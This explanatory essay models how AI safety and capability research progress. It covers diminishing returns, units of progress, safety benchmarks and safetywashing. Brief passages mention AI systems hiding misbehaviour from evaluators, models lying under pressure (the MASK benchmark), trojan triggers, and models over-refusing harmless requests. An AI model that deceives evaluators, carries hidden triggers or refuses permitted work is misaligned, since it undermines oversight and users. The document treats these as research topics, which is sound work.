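# Modelling the progress of AI safety and capability research: units of progress, diminishing returns and serial dependence

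## What a model of research progress contains

A model of research progress is a simplified account, often two or three equations, of how fast a field advances for a given amount of work. Economists developed such models to explain why economies keep growing. Forecasters now use them to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach a given level of ability and how much safer those systems would be if researchers had more time.

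Nearly all models of research progress start from the same causal chain. Research input, meaning people's time, AI labour and computing power, produces results. These accumulate into a research stock, which is everything that past work has established. The stock then changes an outcome that someone cares about, such as the date on which AI can do a certain job or the chance of a catastrophe.

### The chain from input to outcome

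*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) specifies every link for one imaginary AI company. The input is computing power, or compute, which doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses half of it to make models more capable, 5 percent to make them safer and the rest to serve customers. The capability work raises an index that runs from 0 (an AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task). The safety work builds a separate stock of knowledge. The hazard is the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not already lost it. It rises with capability and falls with safety knowledge.

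The modeller has a choice to make at each link. For the input, adding hours of AI labour to hours of human labour assumes that one can substitute for the other, which there is some reason to doubt. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It names compute as another limit. If that is right, a model needs at least two kinds of input, and a shortage of one can limit progress even when the other is abundant.

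A model of research progress also specifies how much faster research goes when the input grows. In Gan's scenario, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute gives twice the speed. Gan also makes research speed depend on the stock. With the same compute, the AI at the top of the index does research ten times as fast as the AI at the bottom. Most industries have no such feedback, since a better aeroplane, for example, does not help to design its successor.

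The modeller also has to choose a unit for the stock of progress (years of effort, number of results, or the value of those results), and "twice as much progress" means something different in each. Another choice is how long old results stay useful. A method for inspecting today's AI models may not work on next year's, and Gan's conclusions depend on how well safety knowledge carries over from weaker models to stronger ones.

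The link from stock to outcome has the least evidence. Gan measures safety knowledge by how many times it halves the hazard. In the main scenario, one halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety research. A year of research would therefore halve the hazard about four times, leaving roughly a sixteenth of it for a model of the same capability. But Gan fitted that rate to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and acknowledges that nobody has measured safety research in units of hazard. If the research were half as productive, about a quarter of the hazard would remain after a year.

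*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this link quite differently. In its model, a technology is either bad or good, and it can switch from bad to good at a rate that tends to fall as the technology is used on a larger scale, because large-scale harms are harder to fix. AI safety research is one possible cause of the switch. The rate depends only on scale and date, so a year of heavy research and a year of light research at the same scale give the same chance of a switch. This is adequate for asking how fast to deploy a technology, but it doesn't help someone decide how much to spend on safety research.

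### Capability research and safety research

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less compute. Safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and evaluation (testing what it can and will do). In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) count both as AI research and development and describe the same stages for both: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The categories overlap, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions better may make it both safer and more useful.

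One reason to model safety and capability research together is that they compete for a company's chips. The bigger reason is that the outcome may depend on whether a dangerous capability or the safeguard against it arrives first. Suppose the capability is five years away and the safeguard is six. Doubling the speed of both brings them to two and a half years and three years, so the safeguard still arrives second, but the unprotected period shrinks from a year to six months. Speeding up only the safeguard by a quarter brings it forward to 4.8 years, just before the capability.

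In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but possible to affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He coined the term "differential technological development" for holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies.

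Sandbrink and colleagues propose much the same policy in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They say it requires the ability to foresee how technologies will affect one another's risks and to change the technologies' relative timing, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible.

*"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* (MichaelA, 2021) distinguishes three motives for wanting slower AI development. The first is to influence the order in which technologies arrive. The second is to have a technology advance in small steps, which give people more warning than jumps do. The third is to leave more time for protective work of every kind, including norms and institutions that nobody has planned yet. A forecaster studying order needs to model two research stocks with separate arrival dates, while one studying gradualness needs to model the size of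 the jumps, which a single arrival date leaves out.

Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research, because its progress is harder to measure. A system that hides its misbehaviour can look like one that has stopped misbehaving. Companies' figures tend to measure input. OpenAI reported in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September. That figure does not measure how much safety knowledge those weeks produced, and OpenAI had written in September that it could not assume safety would keep pace.

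### Crowding, depletion and serial dependence

Doubling every input to a factory should at least double its output, because the owner can do the same thing twice. Research has no such guarantee. As Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one. Repetition is only one of the ways in which extra input can fail to speed up research, and people often conflate them.

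Suppose a team of ten researchers must find three results. Each result takes ten researcher-months (a researcher-month is one researcher working for one month), so all three take thirty. If the team splits the work perfectly, it finishes in three months.

Now suppose half of the team's work repeats something a colleague is already doing. The ten people then do only five people's worth of work and need six months. This effect, called crowding, comes from the number of people working at the same time, so a smaller team would take longer but might duplicate less work and get more done per researcher-month.

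If there is no repetition and the results differ in difficulty, requiring ten, twenty and forty researcher-months, the ten-person team spends one month on the first, two on the second and four on the third. Nobody wastes effort, but each new result takes more work than the last because the easier ones have already been found. We can call this depletion. Spreading the work over a longer period would not help, because the third result takes forty researcher-months whether four people work on it or forty.

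The last case again has three equally hard results, but each now depends on an experiment that takes four months regardless of team size. The team can do its own work while the experiments run. If the results are independent, it starts all three experiments at once and finishes in four months. If the results are serially dependent, so that nobody can design the next experiment until the previous one has finished, the team needs twelve months. The delay depends on the fixed running time as much as on the order. If ten people could split the work on each result perfectly and had no experiments to wait for, they could find the three results one after another, in a month each, and take no longer than if they had worked on all three at once.

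The cases differ when ten more people are hired. If twenty people on the crowded team would repeat 70 percent of the work, they would get as much done as six people who repeated none.

| What slows the team | Ten people | Twenty people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Crowding | 6 months | 5 months |
| Depletion | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| Serial dependence | 12 months | 12 months |

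Economists usually model crowding and depletion with one exponent each, written here as λ and β. Planners account for serial dependence by finding the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

The causes are hard to tell apart in historical data. The crowded team doubles its headcount and speeds up by a fifth. Someone who saw only those two figures could easily conclude that the problems had become harder, and would then give the wrong advice, because having fewer people work at once reduces crowding but not depletion.

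Trammell objects that the standard growth models allow for crowding and depletion but put no ceiling on speed. In those models, technology can advance arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at the same time. His counterexample is a robot factory that wants to produce more robots for the same cost. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to let engineers test many changes in parallel, could raise the ceiling. According to Trammell, how fast the ceiling rises is an empirical question that researchers have barely studied.

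### When AI systems do the research

These distinctions matter more in late 2026 than they did a few years ago, because research input is no longer limited by the number of people a company can hire. Before June, OpenAI's research organisation used less labour from agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) than from its human staff. By mid-August, it was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to the company's November figures, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own also rose, from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

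Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's. OpenAI's research labour is then 4.1 times what its staff supply. If the work divides perfectly and the problems get no harder, research goes 4.1 times as fast as it would with the staff alone. If labour follows the square-root rule that Gan uses for compute, it goes about twice as fast. If everyone is waiting for training runs of fixed length, it goes no faster at all. The same measurement of input supports three very different forecasts, and the gap between them comes entirely from assumptions about crowding, depletion and order. (Treating the workdays as equal is probably generous. People had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.)

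METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the actual effect at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), METR's staff used internal data that Anthropic provided over about eleven weeks and interviews with employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes the conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

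Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. The extrapolation holds only if crowding, depletion and serial dependence stay mild while AI labour keeps growing. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further capability progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it.

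## Measuring progress in effort, results or value

Suppose researchers find a way to detect when an AI system is lying. We could measure this advance by the effort it took, say forty researcher-years. We could also measure it by its result, such as a detector that catches 90 percent of the lies in a test, or by its estimated value, perhaps a fall in the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9 percent. Any of these can serve as the unit for a research stock, but the choice matters because the same research can show diminishing returns in one unit and constant returns in another.

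### Effort

Effort is easier to count than results or value. A company knows how many researchers it employs, and a forecaster can compare a field of 300 people with one of 3,000 without understanding what any of them do. Effort is also a simple measure of how hard a problem is. If a problem needs 1,000 researcher-years, 100 people could solve it in ten years, provided they can divide the work.

Measuring progress in effort treats hours as interchangeable, so a beginner's year counts as much as an expert's. It also counts work that turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose one team building a detector spends thirty researcher-years on a method that fails and then ten on one that works, while another team starts with the working method. Both end up with the same detector, but measured by effort, the first team has made four times as much progress. A forecaster may still want to include the failures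 when estimating how long the next problem will take, since the next team won't know in advance which method works either.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried to deal with the unequal value of hours. It commissioned cost-effectiveness models that count quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines one QARY as a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs). Any other career converts into QARYs by multiplication:

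QARYs per person = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The integral runs over the sixty years after a programme starts. Scientist-equivalence weights people by job, with a professor counting as 10, a research scientist as 1, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. The time discount makes research worth 20 percent less for each year of delay, so work done eight years from now counts for about a sixth as much as the same work done today. The argument for such a steep discount is that new research fields often grow exponentially at first, which gives the earliest researchers an outsized influence on later ones.

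The post's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. With every other factor set to 1, each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The programme yields 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

The adjustments can be much larger, as in the post's example of paying one scientist $500,000 to work for a year on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off in a model. The post assumes that this scientist has ten times the average ability and that the topic is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which makes the year worth 100 QARYs. Discounting and a productivity slightly below its peak reduce the total to 84. The adjustment from 1 to 84 comes almost entirely from judgments about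 the scientist's ability and the topic's relevance.

By this point the QARY is closer to a measure of value than of effort. The post describes its assumptions as first-pass guesses from surveys of practitioners and from the Center's staff. According to the post, switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. The discount rate can also change the ranking. Of the four student programmes compared, a university student group comes first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

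QARYs also count unneeded work. Relevance depends only on the topic, so a year on a failed approach to trojans scores the same as a year on a successful one. If two teams make the same discovery, both get full credit.

### Results

Counting results leaves out effort that came to nothing, but it assumes that the count tracks what matters. Paper counts do this poorly, since duplicate papers raise them too. Patent counts have a similar weakness. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that a change in patent law can raise or lower the number of patents when research has not changed.

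Capability research has better measures, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which Chan and colleagues recommend tracking from year to year. If developers can reach last year's benchmark score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. In practice, a company that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model on half as many chips. The measure also puts very different ideas on one scale. Erdil and colleagues use it to follow Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. The many small improvements show up as a gradual rise in efficiency, and the introduction of neural networks in 2020 shows up as a jump.

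Efficiency at a fixed task is a poor measure of abilities that older models lacked, so forecasters combine benchmarks to measure those. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Estimated ability rises roughly linearly over the years, although the method doesn't use dates.

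Epoch publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and its size is arbitrary because Epoch could have put them 200 points apart instead.

The straight line doesn't prove that progress is steady. Erdil and colleagues note that a modeller with some measure X of efficiency may not know whether to use X, its logarithm or its exponential as the research stock. If X gains the same number of points each year, its exponential doubles at regular intervals. They suggest choosing the version for which exponential growth in research input eventually gives exponential growth in the stock, because the standard equation for research progress behaves that way. A modeller who sees input growing exponentially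 and the index rising linearly would then use the exponential of the index. This makes the equation fit, but it doesn't show whether the latest ten points were worth as much as the previous ten.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Safety research has plenty of benchmarks too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many of them measure something other than general ability. They scored 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then extracted the first principal component of the scores, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They used each model's position along this component as its capabilities score.

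Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, which was scored so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

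| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
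| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked general capability closely. A developer could raise its scores on those just by training a bigger model and then present the gain as safety progress, which the paper calls safetywashing.

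Calibration shows how much a result can depend on the formula used to measure it. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, and another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the score also improves with accuracy. In the study, Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 percent for a measure that isolates calibration error.

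A property can correlate highly with capability and still be important. If bigger models really are more truthful, their users benefit. But the score cannot serve as a separate stock of safety knowledge in a model of research progress, because spending on capability would raise it even if all safety research stopped. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow.

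A low correlation with capability is weak evidence that a benchmark measures something other than capability. A benchmark that gave out random scores would also have a correlation near zero, and it would measure nothing. The figures also cover only the chat models of the time, and such relationships can reverse. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but still larger ones later did better.

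Some of the same researchers later built a benchmark that separates a safety property, honesty, from ability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to say something false. A model that contradicts its own belief has lied, whether or not the belief was correct. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 percent with accuracy and −59.9 percent with honesty, which is good evidence that MASK measures something other than knowledge. But the benchmark covers only explicit falsehoods, so a model that misleads by omission can still score well.

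Another response is to measure something closer to harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes testing which malicious tasks a person and a model can accomplish together, instead of grading the model's answers alone. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms. They warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

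Part of the reason is that some dangerous requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. These rates are similar, but after the adjustment, the model would answer about one harmful request per 100,000 queries in the first category and seven in the second. The adjusted measure still counts all harmful answers equally, although some do far more damage than others.

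The most recent large comparison of benchmarks suggests that researchers are not yet close to a single safety score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to test. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models quite differently. In a subset of the data, the format of the test (such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model) was a better predictor than its subject of which benchmarks would agree. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can raise one safety score while lowering another.

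Safetywashing is also still a problem. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, behaves more like a reasoning score. Companies often report this accuracy score as the only bias result for new commercial models.

Scores on capability benchmarks, by contrast, mostly rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues found that tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning are hard to tell apart, which makes it harder to measure reasoning separately but easier to build a single index. Safety benchmarks have no such common factor. Desai and colleagues caution that this may be because safety is several different things, in which case better tests would not produce a single number. A forecaster can therefore take an imperfect capability stock from published data, but has to choose which aspects of safety to count and how to weight them.

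### Value

One way to weight results is by their effect on what people ultimately care about. A unit of value might be a percentage point of success probability or a halving of risk. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a smaller unit, the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. In one of its models, an additional career in AI safety averts 49 microdooms.

That figure comes from three assumptions about the whole field: growing the workforce from one person to 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, the benefit rises with the logarithm of the workforce, and 350 people already work on the problem. If the workforce were 3,500 instead, a new person would avert about five microdooms. The estimate doesn't specify what that person would discover. Value units put every kind of safety work on one scale, but someone has to assess the value. Here the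 modeller assumed it, and Gan's halvings of the hazard rest on forecasters' judgments.

Value is also hard to measure because the value of an advance depends on what else people know. Suppose a safeguard needs both a lie detector and a method for correcting the lies it finds, and that together they lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Neither lowers the risk alone. If the detector comes first, it appears worthless and the correction method appears to be worth 10 points. If the correction method comes first, it appears worthless and the detector appears to be worth 10 points. Crediting each with the 10 points it adds when the other already exists gives a total of 20 points, twice what the safeguard achieves.

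The same problem arises when each result is useful on its own. Suppose two unrelated safeguards each halve the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 40 percent, either one alone removes 20 percentage points, but the two together remove only 30. Measuring progress in halvings is easier here, because each safeguard counts as one halving whichever comes first. It would not help with the detector and the correction method, because the first of them to arrive produces no halvings.

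### The same research in different units

Suppose each month of safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk. For easy arithmetic, let the risk of catastrophe start at 100 percent. The first month removes 10 percentage points, and the second removes 9, a tenth of the remaining 90. After n months the remaining risk is 0.9ⁿ.

| Month | Risk left at the end | Percentage points removed that month | Halvings that month |
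|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 9.0 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 6.6 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 3.9 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 12.2% | 1.4 | 0.15 |

Progress in the tenth month is less than 40 percent of the first month's when measured in percentage points, but it is the same every month when measured in halvings, with a full halving always taking about 6.6 months. Both columns describe the same research. The percentage-point gains shrink because each month's 10 percent applies to a smaller remaining risk, not because the researchers have run out of easy problems or got in one another's way.

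If each month instead removed a fixed 10 percentage points, returns would be constant measured in percentage points but increasing measured in halvings. Going from 100 percent to 90 percent is 0.15 of a halving, while going from 20 percent to 10 percent is a full halving.

A model that measures progress in months of effort cannot show diminishing returns, because each month of work adds one month to the total even if nobody learns anything.

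Other units give intermediate answers. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) expresses safety as log odds, the base-10 logarithm of the chance of safety divided by the chance of disaster. A 99.99 percent chance of safety comes to about 4, roughly the number of nines. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value each month, the first month adds 0.087 to the log odds and the tenth month adds 0.056. Returns diminish, but more slowly than in percentage points. Once the risk is small they hardly diminish, because each halving of the risk then adds almost the same amount to the log odds.

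The right unit depends on its purpose. Someone weighing the harm from another month's delay against the lives it might save needs percentage points, since the expected number of deaths is proportional to the probability. By that measure, the tenth month of delay prevents fewer expected deaths than the first. Someone modelling how fast researchers learn may prefer halvings of the probability, which occur at a constant rate in this example. It is a mistake to apply an estimate from one setting to the other, for instance by treating the shrinking monthly reductions in percentage points as evidence that safety problems are getting harder.

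### Ratios of safety to capability

Differential technological development, Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, can lead people to say things like "this project produces two units of safety for one of capability". Such a ratio has no meaning until both units are defined. Suppose that in one year a company's safety team halves the risk from a given model twice, while its capability team doubles efficiency once. The ratio of safety to capability progress is two to one if the company counts halvings of risk and doublings of efficiency. It is one to one if the company instead counts each fourfold reduction in risk as one unit of safety. If the company counts halvings of risk but measures capability on an index where a doubling of efficiency is worth five points, the ratio is two to five.

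Fixing the units doesn't settle which ratio is useful. Suppose the risk starts at 40 percent, the capability work doesn't change it, and both teams repeat their performance the next year. The risk falls to 10 percent in the first year and 2.5 percent in the second. The ratio is two halvings per doubling in both years, but measured in percentage points per doubling, it falls from 30 to 7.5. From the same data, one analyst could report that safety research is keeping pace and another that it is falling behind.

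Effort provides a common unit. "Two researcher-years of safety work for each researcher-year of capability work" describes staffing clearly but doesn't show which field is advancing faster. Risk could also be a common unit. If a doubling of efficiency adds three percentage points of risk and each safety advance removes two, two safety advances more than offset one doubling. Anyone making that claim needs estimates of both effects and must state which other safeguards are already in place.

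Some comparisons between safety and capability research need no common unit. One is whether a safeguard will arrive before the capability it guards against, which is a comparison of dates. Another is how much each field has sped up relative to its own earlier pace. If a new tool doubles the rate at which safety knowledge is growing at a given moment, the rate doubles whether the modeller counts halvings or percentage points, because the conversion between them at that moment is the same with or without the tool. A modeller can therefore meaningfully say that AI has doubled the pace of capability research and raised the pace of safety research by half.

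Chan and colleagues recommend that companies collect this kind of evidence by comparing how well AI performs on safety and capability research tasks, and by asking staff on different teams how much it speeds them up. These measures are practical, but they mostly show how quickly people finish tasks. A safety team that runs experiments twice as fast has doubled the pace of its field only if it learns as much from each experiment as before. Checking that requires a measure of research output, which safety research still lacks.

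## Why returns diminish when problems differ in size and difficulty

Diminishing returns can appear or vanish with the choice of unit, but they also arise partly because problems differ in how much work they take. Some take a thousand times as much as others, and researchers often don't know in advance which ones. Even if every researcher-year contributed the same amount of work, later years would therefore tend to produce less progress than earlier ones.

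### One problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody can say even roughly how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or to write down a precise account of human values. In an Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) presented simple models for deciding how much effort such problems deserve. In the essay version, a problem is solved completely once the effort put into it reaches a threshold D, and any smaller effort achieves nothing.

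Someone who cannot guess even the order of magnitude of D might think it equally likely to lie between 1 and 10 researcher-years, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale in this way gives a log-uniform distribution. If D lies between x and y, the chance of having solved the problem after z researcher-years is

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

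With x = 1 and y = 1,000, the denominator is 6.9. Doubling z adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the numerator, so each doubling of effort adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it is from 1 researcher-year to 2 or from 100 to 200.

One more researcher-year adds 1/(z ln(y/x)), which is 1.4 percentage points after 10 years of work and 0.14 points after 100. The gain shrinks because an extra year increases the total by a tenth in the first case and a hundredth in the second, so it covers less of the range where the threshold might be, even though the work has not become harder.

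Those figures are the chances before anyone starts work. A team that has already spent z years without success knows that D is larger than z, which raises its chance of success in the next year to 1/(z ln(y/z)). This chance is 2.2 percentage points after 10 years and 0.43 after 100. It falls to a minimum of 0.27 points after 368 years, then rises to a full point after 900, but only because the model assumes that 1,000 years must be enough.

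Cotton-Barratt's alternative, a Pareto distribution, has no upper limit. After z years without success, the chance of solving the problem in the next year is about α/z, where a smaller α means a harder problem. If α is 1, a team that has failed so far always has an even chance of succeeding by doing as much work again. Under both distributions, the value of another year is roughly inversely proportional to the work already done, but Cotton-Barratt thinks people will find it easier to guess an upper limit than α.

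### A field of many problems

For a single problem, the smooth curve describes only the planner's expectations, because the actual result is a step from unsolved to solved. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that a whole field's actual results can follow the same curve. In a field with many disparate problems, total benefit tends to rise with the logarithm of total resources, except near the field's beginning and end.

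The argument depends on three assumptions: difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose a field has thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100. If researchers start with the easiest, they solve the first ten in 10 researcher-years, the next ten in another 100 and the last ten in another 1,000, so each roughly tenfold increase in total effort yields ten more results.

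If the problems also differ in value, researchers do best to take them in order of value per unit of effort, highest first. As long as value varies much less than the effort required, this ratio still ranges over several orders of magnitude and the same reasoning applies.

Researchers rarely know enough to follow the best order. Cotton-Barratt therefore also considers researchers who know nothing about the problems in their field and split their effort equally among all of them. The easiest problems are still solved first. In a spreadsheet example with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, the rate of progress after 1,000 units of effort is about a quarter of the rate after 200. Under the logarithmic law, it would be a fifth. Returns diminish a little more slowly here because each solved problem frees effort for the remaining ones.

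Some other ways of working remove the diminishing returns. Suppose researchers in the thirty-problem field pick a problem at random, finish it and then pick another. Each result takes 37 researcher-years on average, from the first to the last, so returns are constant. But the first 110 researcher-years produce only about three results instead of twenty. Better judgment about what to work on would raise early output and also make returns diminish more steeply, so falling returns may just mean that researchers are choosing their problems well.

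Mathematics offers some evidence that researchers do not always solve the easier problems first. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open questions, and in recent years people began using large language models on them. In an early account, Scientific American reported that most of the help was an enhanced literature search. In many other cases, the models combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions. Some of these problems had therefore remained listed as open although they needed little further work, because nobody had combined the relevant results.

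### The evidence for the logarithmic law

If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, results should arrive at a steady rate. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated linearly while resources grew exponentially, and inferred that returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt reached the same conclusion from theory before finding Rescher's work, and added several examples.

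The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending has risen exponentially. That fits the law, but stricter regulation could produce the same pattern, and Cotton-Barratt grants that depletion may not be the whole explanation. Rescher's evidence depends on who decides which discoveries are first-rate. If historians or prize committees pick about the same number of great discoveries from every decade, the total will rise linearly regardless of how research is actually progressing.

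The logarithmic law can also explain experience curves, the pattern in many industries where each doubling of production lowers the cost per item by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the effort going into learning is proportional to production and that the benefits of breakthroughs multiply. If each doubling of production brings one breakthrough, and each breakthrough cuts costs by a fifth, then costs fall by a fifth with each doubling. On this account, Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, has the same cause as the rising cost of new drugs. The number of breakthroughs grows logarithmically with effort in both cases, but their benefits multiply for chips and add up for drugs.

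Cotton-Barratt also points out that people's quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of what they consume. This is weak support for a claim about research, because a household that buys clean water before a mansion knows what each costs.

A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, cited by Cotton-Barratt, compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones, where four times as many people produced twice as many first-rate contributors. If first-rate contributors are a fair proxy for progress, a forecaster who applied the logarithm to a young field would underestimate what extra people could add.

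Data on mathematical conjectures are more direct evidence of how difficulty is distributed. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The share still open fell exponentially with age, with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture had about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved each year, regardless of its age.

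A Pareto distribution of difficulty produces exactly this pattern if the total effort spent on each conjecture grows exponentially. The yearly chance that an open conjecture is solved is then α times the growth rate of effort, so 3 percent growth would imply an α of about 0.2. With a log-uniform distribution, the share still open would instead fall in a straight line. But constant effort with a constant chance of a lucky solution would also produce an exponential, and AI Impacts did not measure effort. It also warns that its data may be biased, since people may remember a conjecture because it stayed open so long.

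### When only the best result counts

In the logarithmic law, progress is the sum of the values of separate results. But a factory uses only its best process, and a company that tries a hundred training methods may use only the best one. Progress then depends on how the value of the best of N attempts grows with N.

After N independent attempts, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/N. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a precise version of this for any continuous distribution and compares it to weather records: if the climate is stable, any of the past N days is equally likely to have been the hottest. To estimate the best score, we can therefore look for the score that a single attempt exceeds with probability 1/N. If scores are normally distributed, the chance of exceeding the average by z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Setting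 this equal to 1/N gives

z ≈ √(2 ln N)

The table compares this with the exact average for normal scores and with two distributions with heavier tails, where extreme scores are more common. In the Pareto column, the chance of exceeding a score x is 1/x².

| Attempts | Normal, √(2 ln N) | Normal, exact | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 18 |
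| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 177 |

The columns use different units, so only the growth down each column is meaningful. With normal scores, each doubling of attempts adds less to the best result than the one before, so returns are worse than logarithmic. With exponential scores, each doubling adds the same amount. With Pareto scores, a hundred times as many attempts make the best result ten times as good.

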